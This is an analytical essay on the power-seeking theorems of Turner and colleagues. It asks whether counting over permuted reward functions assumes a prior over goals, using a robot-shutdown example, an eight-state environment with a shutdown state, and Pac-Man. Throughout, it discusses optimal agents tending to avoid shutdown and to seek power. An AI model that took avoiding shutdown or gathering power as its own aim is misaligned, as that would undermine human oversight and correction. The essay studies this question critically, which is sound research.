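# Does counting over permuted reward functions assume a prior over an agent's goals?

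## What is counted, and what the dispute is about

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that act to score as highly as possible on some goal. They concern the number of goals for which an agent would do better in one of two situations than in the other, such as being switched off and staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which was published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021.

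The idea behind the theorems predates them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as staying in existence or acquiring resources, make success more likely for a very wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. People who worry about advanced AI rely on it because it seems to let them make predictions about systems whose goals nobody knows yet.

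"A wide range of goals" is vague. The obvious way to make it precise is to put a probability distribution over goals, but then that distribution needs justifying. Turner and colleagues define "most goals" in a way that seems to avoid choosing a distribution. They take any goal, rearrange it in every possible way, and count the rearrangements for which their claim holds. Critics reply that counting each rearrangement once is already a choice of distribution, and the most even-handed one available.

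### A four-state example

A Markov decision process is a simple model of an agent acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In general the rule gives probabilities, but in the example here each action has one certain result.

Suppose a robot starts in a Hall. It can switch itself off, which puts it in the state Off permanently, or walk to a Workshop. In the Workshop it can stay or go on to a Garden, where it can stay or walk back to the Workshop. It can never return to the Hall.

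So far the robot has no goal. A reward function supplies one by assigning a number to each state, and the robot collects that number at every step it spends there. Later rewards count for less. This is discounting: a reward that arrives t steps from now gets multiplied by γ^t, where γ (the discount rate) lies between 0 and 1. The value of a path through the states is then

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

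With γ at 0.9, a robot that enters Off on its next step and collects 1 there forever gets a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state.

Suppose the rewards are 0 in the Hall, 3 in Off, 1 in the Workshop and 0 in the Garden. Switching off earns the robot 27 and walking on earns it at most 9, so the optimal policy switches off. It's an odd goal, but the model allows it.

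Now suppose someone knows the layout but not the rewards, like the engineer Turner and colleagues mention, who is about to deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing exactly what reward it will optimise. Whether switching off is likely to be optimal depends on what she believes about the rewards. The probability is 1 if she is sure of the rewards above, and 0 if she is sure that only the Workshop carries a reward. Turner and colleagues make this point about their own example. It also holds for POWER, their measure of how well an agent can do from a given state on average across goals, since under some reward distributions a shutdown state has the most POWER.

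### Rearranging a goal

They avoid the problem by using permutations, which relabel the states so that the same numbers go to different states. If the Hall keeps its 0, the numbers 3, 1 and 0 can go to the other three states in six ways. The totals in the table assume a discount rate of 0.9.

| Version | Off | Workshop | Garden | Total from switching off | Best total from walking on | Optimal choice |
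|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 9 | switch off |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 8.1 | switch off |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 27 | walk on |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 24.3 | walk on |
| E | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | walk on |
| F | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25.2 | walk on |

These six versions make up the orbit of the reward function: everything that permutations can turn it into. (Strictly, the theorems permute the Hall too. That gives twelve versions, because two of the four numbers are 0, and walking on is optimal in eight of them, the same two thirds.)

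Walking on is better in four of the six versions when γ is above one third. When γ is below one third, Off becomes better in version D, because D's reward of 3 lies one step further away than the 1 in Off. The orbit then splits three against three. Walking on never does worse than this even split, for a reason that the general theorems also rely on.

The permutation that swaps the numbers on Off and Workshop and leaves everything else alone is an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the original. Wherever switching off is strictly better, Off must have a larger number than the Workshop, because otherwise the robot could do at least as well by standing in the Workshop for ever. After the swap, the Workshop has the larger number, so walking on is strictly better. For example, the swap turns A into C and B into E. It never turns two different versions into the same one, so each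 version that makes switching off optimal has its own counterpart that makes walking on optimal, and the first group can't outnumber the second. The swap does not always turn a version that makes walking on optimal into one that makes switching off optimal. It turns D into F, and both make walking on optimal when the robot discounts lightly.

That argument doesn't depend on the numbers 3, 1 and 0, so it works for any reward function on this layout, and therefore for every orbit. We can call a claim an orbit-majority claim if it holds for at least as many members of every orbit as its reverse does. Turner and colleagues prove such claims for a broad class of environments in which the options on one side contain a relabelled copy of the options on the other. They also permute distributions over reward functions by relabelling the states in each function that a distribution covers. So if an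 engineer is 90 per cent sure of version A and 10 per cent sure of version C, that belief also has an orbit, which consists of every belief obtained from it by relabelling the states.

### One vote each

The argument that this needs no distribution over goals is that the result holds from any starting point. For any goal, even one picked to make shutdown attractive, the orbit contains at least as many versions that make the robot walk on as versions that make it shut down. The same holds for any state of belief about the goal, including complete certainty, so nobody has to say which goals are common or natural. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so versions favoring shutdown can't outnumber the others in any family of goals closed under rearrangement. The asymmetry comes from the layout (Off is a dead end and the Workshop is not), which is a fact about the environment whatever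 anyone believes about the agent.

The critics accept this arithmetic, and their point concerns what "most" means. The theorem covers every orbit, so it does not depend on how one spreads belief between orbits. Within a single orbit, however, "most" means four versions against two, and that comparison weights all six versions equally, as a uniform probability distribution over the orbit would. If A and B instead have probability 0.4 each and the other four have 0.05 each, the robot switches itself off with probability 0.8, even though the count is still four to two.

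In a footnote, Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as "voting" on which state has more POWER. They concede that this description and the word "most" put the counting measure on each orbit, although one might expect people to specify some members more often than others. In their discussion section, they also limit their expectation of power-seeking to cases without prior information, and add that in practice some prior information is available.

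The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. They still disagree about what an orbit count gives anyone reason to expect, and in that disagreement "most goals favour X" can mean at least three things.

### Sets, ignorance and forecasts

As a statement about the size of sets, the claim means that in each orbit, at least as many members make X optimal as make the alternative optimal. The theorems establish this, and nobody contests it. It needs no prior, just as "most whole numbers below ten are greater than three" needs none, and it says nothing about any particular agent. The dispute is over the steps from this reading to the other two.

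Turning the count into a probability for someone who doesn't know the agent's goal requires a further premise. The usual candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Tarsney (2025) takes this step explicitly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He paraphrases "most final goals" as the goals of an agent whose utility function is randomly generated, says that the randomness represents our ignorance, and concludes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be exactly as likely as each of its permutations. On that assumption, the robot in the Hall, with the numbers 3, 1 and 0 to be shared out and a discount rate of 0.9, walks on with probability two thirds. This seems a respectable way to use the count, but it clearly assumes a prior over the agent's goals.

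Whether ignorance justifies equal weights is an old problem. A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates it with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint. Each method is uniform over something different, and "at random" doesn't specify which to use. The post's author suspects that many arguments about future AI goals rely on something like a uniform prior that is underspecified in this way. A finite orbit avoids this ambiguity once the list of states is fixed, since there is only one way to weight its six versions equally, but the list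 is also a modelling choice.

The other step leads to a forecast that systems people actually build will tend to do X. Bostrom's original claim includes this forecast. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits the claim into Goal Realization, which says that some means would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. The inference from the first to the second can fail because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many things he wants, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

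Thorstad then turns to the orbit count itself and calls it "motivationally inert". An agent maximises the values it has, not the permuted ones. For the permutations to matter, the agent would have to have been able to end up with them easily, so that a shutdown-seeking agent was in some sense lucky. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped them. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value, yet he is no more likely than before to have turned out a criminal.

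This seems right, but the example relies on our knowing a good deal about how people acquire their values. It therefore doesn't refute the reading based on ignorance for anyone who really is ignorant. Thorstad applies the lesson to machines by assuming that a capable system would be a reasonably good learner of values, trained in reasonably good conditions. Those who fear power-seeking AI dispute that assumption. He grants that it is hard to assess inside the model of Turner and colleagues, which contains no learning or training.

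A commenter on the forum post objects that almost any way of laying out the space of goals will give friendly goals a tiny share, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, he says, hardly any would produce one with legs, yet natural selection produces legs without much trouble. He argues that what matters is how hard it is to set up a process that selects for the trait, and the share of sequences tells you little about that. Still, he allows that counting should shift a person's opinion somewhat, though less the further the count is from how systems are trained.

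People who accept the ignorance reading can still be cautious about forecasts. Tarsney thinks there is truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he argues that it may predict little, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Turner went further in May 2023, when he added a note to his earlier forum post on the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post's narrow technical claims correct but the post itself "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals that people intend. He objected to how the post treats reward. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward is a signal that changes the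 system, and the trained system may have some other goal or nothing that deserves to be called one.

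## Two rooms and a shutdown state: ordering power without choosing a goal distribution

Turner's later doubts concern how the theory applies to trained systems and don't affect the mathematics. The eight-state environment that Turner and colleagues use as their running example is the easiest place to see what the mathematics establishes. An agent begins at a start state and can move into a left room, move into a right room, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. From the entrance the agent goes to the lower or the upper state, and after that it can't get back to the entrance or the start. In the right room it can stay in either of those two states or move between them as often as it likes. The left room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in the upper state and must return to the lower one on its next step.

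In the right room, an agent has every option it has in the left room, plus the option of staying in the upper state forever. In shutdown, it has only one possible future. The agent therefore seems to have the most control over its future in the right room and the least in shutdown, and Turner and colleagues wanted a definition of power that would let them prove this.

### What POWER measures

For a state s, a discount rate γ and a distribution D over reward functions, they define

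POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total an agent can collect from s when the reward function is R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so that reward reflects no control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the scale of a single reward. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step after the current one collects γ/(1 − γ) from those steps, which the factor rescales to 1.

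Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent receives the same reward forever, so the POWER of shutdown is the average draw, 1/2. In the right room the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the larger reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.

The left room takes a little more work. Half the time the lower state has the larger reward, and the agent stays there, which is worth 2/3 on average. The other half of the time the upper state has the larger reward, and the best policy alternates between the two. With b for the upper reward and a for the lower, alternating is worth (b + γa)/(1 + γ). The larger draw averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the POWER of the left room is

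½ × 2/3 + ½ × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ) = (4 + 3γ)/(6(1 + γ))

That is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about its next step, 0.588 at γ = 0.9, and close to 7/12 for a very patient agent. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the right room has the most POWER, then the left room, then shutdown.

POWER measures how well a perfect agent could do, which can give odd results. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From a different state, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. A perfect agent does better from the state with three outcomes (3/4 against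 2/3 with uniform rewards). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it would do better from the state with two outcomes (2/3 against 1/2). Turner and colleagues also define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually use, but their main theorems concern perfect agents.

### A belief that puts shutdown first

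The ordering of the rooms and shutdown depends on D. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and both rooms have 0.

The order can reverse without that much certainty. If someone gives the shutdown-only function probability p and spreads the remaining 1 − p over independent uniform rewards as before, shutdown has a POWER of p + (1 − p)/2 and the right room has 2(1 − p)/3. Shutdown therefore has more POWER when p exceeds 1/7. At p = 0.2, shutdown has 0.6 and the right room has 0.53.

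Whether the right room gives more power therefore depends on a belief about the agent's goals, and anyone who disagrees can ask where that belief came from. Turner and colleagues introduced the orbit count to get around this problem.

### Counting rearranged beliefs

They compare two states under every member of D's orbit, which is the set of versions φ·D produced by permutations φ of the states. The eight states here have 8! = 40,320 permutations, so an orbit has at most 40,320 members, even if D covers infinitely many reward functions, as it does in the uniform case.

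State s then has at least as much POWER as state s′ "for most" distributions if, for every D with bounded rewards,

|{D′ in the orbit of D : POWER_D′(s) > POWER_D′(s′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : POWER_D′(s) < POWER_D′(s′)}|

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. Members that give both states the same POWER count for neither side.

The belief that only shutdown carries a reward has a small orbit of eight members, one for each state, because a permutation can only change which state has the reward of 1. The table shows the POWER of shutdown and of the lower state in each room under each member.

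| State that carries the reward | POWER of shutdown | POWER of lower left | POWER of lower right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper left | 0 | 1/(1 + γ) | 0 |
| Right entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right room has more POWER than shutdown under two of the orbit's eight members and less under one. Both have zero POWER under the other five. So the right room has more POWER under "most" members in the sense that two is more than one, but those two are a quarter of the orbit.

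The count between the right room and the left room is 2 to 2, with four members giving them equal POWER. The definition allows a tie, since it requires only at least as many. Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse relation fails, so the right room wins outright in some orbit. One such orbit, when γ is 0.9, is that of the reward function that gives 3 to one state, 2 to another and 0 to the remaining six. Of its 56 versions, 24 give the right room more POWER, 20 give the left room more, and 12 give them the same. The counts differ because the agent can't stay in the upper left state. If that state has the 3 and one of the two right-hand states has the 2, alternating in the left room is worth only 3/1.9, about 1.58, so the right room is better. If the two rooms' rewards are swapped, the right room is still better, because the agent can stay in the state with the 3.

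### Why the left room can never win

The proof pairs up distributions, like the argument about the robot in the Hall, but it now has to work for averages over many reward functions.

Turner and colleagues represent an agent's options at a state as a set of lists. Each list records how often one policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. From the lower left state, only the lists for staying put and for alternating matter, because no other list is ever the single best one. Let φ swap lower left with lower right and upper left with upper right. It turns both lists into lists available from lower right, so in the paper's terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left.

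Take any D under which the left room has more POWER than the right. Then

POWER_φ·D(right) ≥ POWER_D(left) > POWER_D(right) ≥ POWER_φ·D(left)

The first inequality holds because, after φ swaps the rewards, an agent on the right can follow the copies of the left-room policies and collect what those policies earned on the left before the swap. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last inequality holds because each left-room policy now earns what its copy on the right earned before the swap, and the right room's POWER under D was at least that high. This last step works only if φ swaps rewards in both directions, which is why the theorem requires an involution.

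So φ·D gives the right room more POWER. As in the Hall, the swap is an injection, meaning it never maps two distributions to the same one, so the distributions that give the left room more POWER can't outnumber those that give the right room more in any orbit.

With shutdown there are two useful swaps, since its reward can be swapped with that of either right-hand state. If a reward function makes shutdown better than the right room, the swaps give two different functions that make the right room better, and no other starting function produces either of them. The right room therefore beats shutdown by at least 2 to 1 in the orbit of any reward function, unless the two tie for every function in the orbit. Turner and colleagues leave the general issue to future work, asking whether a million such involutions would guarantee a stronger incentive than one.

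### What a majority for POWER leaves open

Each of these majorities compares only two states, and together they need not give a ranking. Suppose all eight rewards differ and the agent cares about almost nothing beyond its next step. The left room has more POWER than shutdown in two thirds of the versions, and the right room has more than the left in half of them, but the full order (right, then left, then shutdown) holds in only 4 out of every 15. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the versions in which one comparison holds may not be the ones in which another holds.

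Having more POWER in a majority of cases also doesn't make an option optimal in a majority of cases. They give an example with one route that keeps three final states within reach and another that leads to only two of them. With uniform rewards and a fully patient agent, the first route has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is a detour unless the best final state is the one the second route can't reach, so it is optimal only a third of the time. POWER averages how much an agent could get, whereas optimality depends only on which option is best for each goal, however small the margin.

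In the eight-state example the two measures agree. Another of their results shows that moving right from the start is optimal at least as often as moving left, in the same orbit-majority sense. It applies here because the agent can enter either room only by moving left or right from the start.

The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects to the definition of "most". Its author thinks that a claim about most reward distributions should refer to a reasonable, broad prior over those distributions, and that the orbit definition, "in certain sense", assumes its conclusion. This is partly fair. Letting any state's reward move to any other state already treats shutdown as one state among eight, with no special connection to anyone's purposes, and the list of eight is also a modelling choice. But the definition doesn't determine which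 option wins. If the right room were a single state that the agent could never leave, it would tie with shutdown in every orbit. The right room wins because the layout gives it two states and lets the agent settle in either.

### When the reward function is known

Turner and colleagues write that their key results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions, because the theorems cover every distribution, including those that put probability 1 on a single function. This is correct but easy to overinterpret.

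Thorstad tests the claim on a reward function that gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two left-room states, 1 to each of the two right-room states, and 0 to the start and the entrances. With γ at 0.9, an agent with this goal gets 27 from shutting down, 16.2 from going left and 8.1 from going right. It therefore shuts down, as it would at any discount rate.

The orbit of this function has 1,680 members. The right room has more POWER than shutdown in 1,020 of them, less in 470 and the same in 190. So the theorem holds, even though the orbit contains a function under which the agent shuts down immediately. Someone who knows the agent's reward function can work out the optimal policy from it, and learns nothing more about that policy from the other 1,679 functions. The theorem guarantees that the right room has at least as much POWER as shutdown in at least half of the orbit, but it doesn't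 identify whether a particular function is in that half.

The one exception is an orbit with a single member, which has to agree with the majority. Any exchangeable distribution, meaning one that gives every permuted version of a reward function the same probability, has such an orbit. Independent uniform rewards are an example, since relabelling the states leaves the distribution unchanged. The orbit of a single known reward function has one member only if the function gives every state the same reward, and then the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

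### From "most prior beliefs" to "most reward functions"

The abstract of the June 2021 preprint claimed that we should expect optimal policies to seek power under "most prior beliefs" about the goal, and it included a known reward function as a special case.

This wording is easy to misread as guidance on what to expect. Suppose a person gives the shutdown-only function probability 0.2 and spreads the rest over uniform rewards. Relabelling the states doesn't change the uniform part of that belief, so the belief has eight versions, one for each state that might carry the special reward. Seven of them rank the right room above shutdown, and the only one that doesn't is the one this person holds. The 7-to-1 majority gives them no reason to change their mind unless they have some further reason to think their belief should look more like its rearrangements, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

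In their NeurIPS abstract, Turner and colleagues write instead that "most reward functions" make it optimal to seek power, without mentioning prior beliefs or a known reward function. This is an improvement because it reads as a claim about a set of functions rather than advice on what to expect. It is still loose, because there are infinitely many reward functions on eight states and the theorems count only within one orbit at a time.

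In the text that accompanies the new abstract, Turner and colleagues still state that the results apply to individual reward functions. They also keep the preprint's concession about prior information, which is that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

That reply is a conjecture about designers, and the theorem supports it less than it seems to. If designers assigned rewards at random, a count of 1,020 to 470 would measure how hard it is to write a reward function that makes the agent shut down. In the eight-state environment this is easy, because a designer can give shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else a 0. It could well be hard in an environment with millions of states, but that depends on which mistakes people make when they write reward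 functions, and those mistakes need not resemble random permutations.

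## Three endings in Pac-Man: what prior the count amounts to

The reward function that Thorstad tested on the eight-state environment has 1,680 versions, too many to look at one by one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses an example with six, few enough to see easily which probability distributions agree with an orbit count, and how far someone's beliefs can depart from them before the count becomes a bad guide.

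The example comes from Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli assume for simplicity that these are the only three endings. They replace the game's usual score with a utility function, which assigns a number to each ending, and Pac-Man goes for the ending with the highest number.

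The numbers 10, 5 and 0 can go to the three endings in six ways.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | survives |

Survival is best in four of the six versions and death in two, because each ending gets the 10 in two versions and Pac-Man stays alive in two of the three endings. An observer who knew only that the rewards were 10, 5 and 0, and who gave each version a probability of 1/6, would expect him to survive with probability 2/3.

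So far this supports the critics, since giving each function probability 1/6 is a uniform prior. But the orbit-majority claim covers every orbit, including those of (1, 0, 0) and (10, 9, 8), so it amounts to a claim about all exchangeable priors, not just the uniform prior over these six functions.

### Exchangeable distributions

Relabelling leaves an exchangeable distribution unchanged, so under it the ghost having 10 and the cherry 5 is as probable as the apple having 10 and the ghost 5. *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) points out that drawing labelled items at random from a set without replacement produces exchangeable labels. Suppose you write 10, 5 and 0 on three balls, put them in an urn, and draw one each for the ghost, the cherry and the apple. Each version in the table then has probability 1/6. An orbit is the set of results that one such urn can produce.

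Independent draws from a single distribution, such as the uniform rewards in the eight-state environment, are also exchangeable. The draws from the urn are exchangeable but not independent, because once the ghost has the 10, neither fruit can have it.

Any mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable, according to a proposition in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023). To draw from a mixture, you pick one of the distributions at random and then draw from it. For example, you could toss a coin to choose between an urn containing 10, 5 and 0 and an urn containing 1, 0 and 0, then draw out all the numbers in the chosen urn one by one. The result is exchangeable however biased the coin is.

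The converse also holds. *Exchangeable Variable Models* (2014) states that every finite sequence of exchangeable variables can be represented as a mixture of urns emptied without replacement in exactly one way. With three yes-or-no variables there are four possible urns, containing zero, one, two or three black balls, and the probabilities of those urns determine the whole distribution.

Mixtures of urns can produce every distribution that mixtures of independent draws can, and others too. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) gives the example of drawing three times from an urn with two red balls and one green, returning the ball each time. Choosing a new urn at random and emptying it gives the same distribution of results if the new urn has three red balls with probability 8/27, two red and one green with probability 12/27, one red and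 two green with probability 6/27, and three green with probability 1/27. But mixtures of independent draws can't reproduce every urn. Any such mixture that sometimes gives the ghost a 10 must sometimes give both the ghost and the cherry a 10, which never happens when the urn holds only one 10.

Because of this difference, a claim can hold for every kind of independent draw and still fail in an orbit. If independent tosses of the same coin give each of two outcomes a utility of 1 or 0, the utilities are at least as likely to be equal as to differ, however biased the coin. They are equal with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of heads, and this is never below 1/2. In the orbit of (1, 0), however, the utilities differ in both members, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

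### Why the count and the family of priors are equivalent

The orbit-majority claim about Pac-Man is that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make survival strictly better as make death strictly better. This is equivalent to the claim that, under every exchangeable distribution, survival is at least as likely to be strictly better as death is. The proof works for any finite list of outcomes and any claim that has a reverse, provided both have well-defined probabilities.

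Suppose the probability claim is true. Pick any orbit and give all its members equal probability. This distribution is exchangeable, because relabelling the outcomes only permutes the orbit's members. The probability that survival is better is then the fraction of members that favour survival, and likewise for death. By the claim, the probability for survival is at least as high as for death, so at least as many members favour survival as favour death. The orbit was arbitrary, so the count holds in all of them.

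Now suppose the count holds in every orbit, and take any exchangeable distribution D. Draw a utility function u from D, then relabel its outcomes with a permutation chosen at random, each being equally likely. No single permutation changes D, so a random choice among them doesn't either, and the shuffled function still has distribution D. But once u is known, the shuffled function is equally likely to be any member of u's orbit. Let N(u) be the size of that orbit, s(u) the number of its members that favour survival, and d(u) the number that favour death. Then

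P(survival better) = E[s(u)/N(u)] ≥ E[d(u)/N(u)] = P(death better)

where E is the average over functions drawn from D. The inequality holds because s(u) is at least d(u) in every orbit. If s(u) is always at least n times d(u), the same argument gives odds of at least n to 1 for survival.

Shuffling also shows that D is a mixture of uniform distributions on orbits, because drawing u determines the orbit and shuffling picks a member of it. This holds even when D covers infinitely many orbits. The no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation algorithms use a closely related equivalence.

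The proof assumes that a random permutation is equally likely to produce each member of the orbit. This needs checking when a function gives several outcomes the same number, because different permutations can then produce the same version. The six permutations of (10, 0, 0) produce only three distinct versions, but each version arises from exactly two permutations because swapping the two zeros changes nothing. Survival is therefore best in two-thirds of cases, whether we count permutations (four of six) or versions (two of three).

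The shares agree in general because every version arises equally often. If φ turns u into v, the only other permutations that do so are those that first shuffle outcomes to which u assigns equal numbers and then apply φ. For Thorstad's reward function, there are 24 ways to shuffle states with equal rewards, so the 40,320 permutations produce each of the 1,680 versions 24 times.

### Which weights stay free

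An exchangeable prior involves two sets of weights. The across-orbit weights express how likely the agent's numbers are to be, for example, 10, 5 and 0 rather than 10, 9 and 8. The within-orbit weights express how likely each arrangement of those numbers is. By the equivalence, an orbit-majority claim allows any across-orbit weights but requires the within-orbit weights to be equal.

An orbit-majority claim is stronger than a claim about one uniform prior because it holds for every exchangeable prior. One observer may think Pac-Man cares far more about one ending than the others, while another thinks he is nearly indifferent between all three. If both have exchangeable priors and no two endings tie for best, both should expect him to survive with probability 2/3.

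Not every claim has this property. Suppose that Pac-Man can't choose his fruit, and a fair coin toss decides whether going right gives him the cherry or the apple. If he maximises expected utility, he goes right when the average of the two fruits' utilities exceeds the ghost's. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, he is equally likely to go either way, because replacing each utility x by 1 − x swaps the two cases and leaves the distribution unchanged. But the majority differs between orbits. Four of the six versions of (10, 9, 0) favour death, because a ghost worth 9 or 10 beats the average of the two fruits. Four of the six versions of (10, 1, 0) favour survival. So neither outcome has a majority in every orbit, and an observer with a different exchangeable prior could reasonably expect Pac-Man to die.

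The critics are right about the requirement of equal weights within each orbit. Someone with an exchangeable prior believes that learning which ending is death tells them nothing about how much the agent values it. This is a strong belief about an agent that somebody designed. It rules out even a slight tendency among designers to give death a low reward. Thorstad calls the model "orbital" and also describes the more familiar approach, in which credences over reward functions determine a credence that each act is optimal. The equivalence lets us translate between the two, but only for credences that treat all rearrangements alike.

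A commenter on Turner's forum post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* suggested that equal probabilities might be reasonable for anyone who has no reason to think one possibility likelier than another. Turner replied that he wasn't making claims about which variants people are likely to specify, only that the vast majority of variants of every objective make power-seeking optimal. That position is consistent, but it means the result doesn't give a probability until someone assigns weights to the variants within each orbit.

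The equivalence can also be applied one level up, where it partly answers the objection in *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*. The post objects that orbits capture only local behaviour, whereas people care about behaviour across the whole space of reward distributions. That space has infinitely many dimensions and no counterpart of the uniform distribution, so the post tries other broad priors. One spreads probability uniformly over the distributions that are certain of a single reward function. Another uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random distributions around a chosen centre, here the uniform distribution. The post describes both as unsuccessful, partly because they make the uniform distribution too central.

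Relabelling the states leaves both of these priors unchanged. A distribution over reward functions has a finite orbit, just as a single function does, so the proof above also works for distributions. Under either prior, a state that wins the orbit count for POWER (the average optimal value reachable from a state) is therefore at least as likely to have more POWER as to have less. The same holds for any prior that relabelling leaves unchanged. However, the author hopes to use the structure of the environment to find a better prior, and if relabelling changes that prior, the orbit result won't apply to it.

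### Where the n comes from

Survival beats death by 2 to 1 in the table, which is a stronger result than "at least as many". Turner and colleagues had left open whether more permutations give a stronger result. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do, as long as the permutations don't overlap.

Their theorem is about decision rules, which take a parameter, such as a utility function, and return the probability of ending up in each set of outcomes. Let A be the set that contains only the ghost and B the set that contains the two fruits. A rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that each turn every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B. The new parameters must be among those the rule allows, and two different permutations must never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points. For any such rule, every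 orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

The proof works by counting parameters. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k distinct parameters that favour B, because a permutation never merges two parameters into one. The n groups of k don't overlap, so at least nk parameters favour B.

In Pac-Man, one permutation swaps the ghost's number with the cherry's, and the other swaps it with the apple's. The first turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5). The second turns them into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). The two permutations can't produce the same result, because the first gives the 10 to the cherry and the second gives it to the apple.

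A rule that ignores which number is highest shows why the overlap condition is needed. Suppose that Pac-Man runs into the ghost under (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and survives under the other three versions. Swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's still turns every version in which he dies into one in which he survives. But the six swaps produce only three different versions, each twice, so the count is 3 to 3 even though two permutations are available.

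Information about plausible goals can enter through the condition on allowed parameters. Suppose an observer is sure that the apple is worth 0, which leaves only (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0). Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's now leads outside the allowed set, and the count within it is 1 to 1. Ruling out the other four versions gives them a weight of zero, and the count treats the remaining two equally. Turner and Tadepalli point out that the simplest form of their definition implicitly assumes that the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every rearrangement of each of its members, because at that stage they aren't considering which parameters are plausible.

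The parameter doesn't have to describe a goal. In another of their examples it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if it is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five settings in which Pac-Man survives, a majority of 5 to 1. All six settings lie in a single orbit, so there are no weights across orbits to vary, and the only exchangeable distribution is the uniform one. For this rule the critics' description is exactly right, and the orbit-majority claim is about one uniform prior. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that chooses death whatever the parameter is, because no permutation changes its choice.

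Turner states the result informally as a scaling law in a forum post. If one set of policies allows n times as many things as another, the first set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the variants of every reward function. In his example, an agent can take a candy immediately, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Waiting is optimal in at least two thirds of variants. Since staying alive in the real world leaves trillions of things to do, he concludes that survival would be optimal for nearly every variant.

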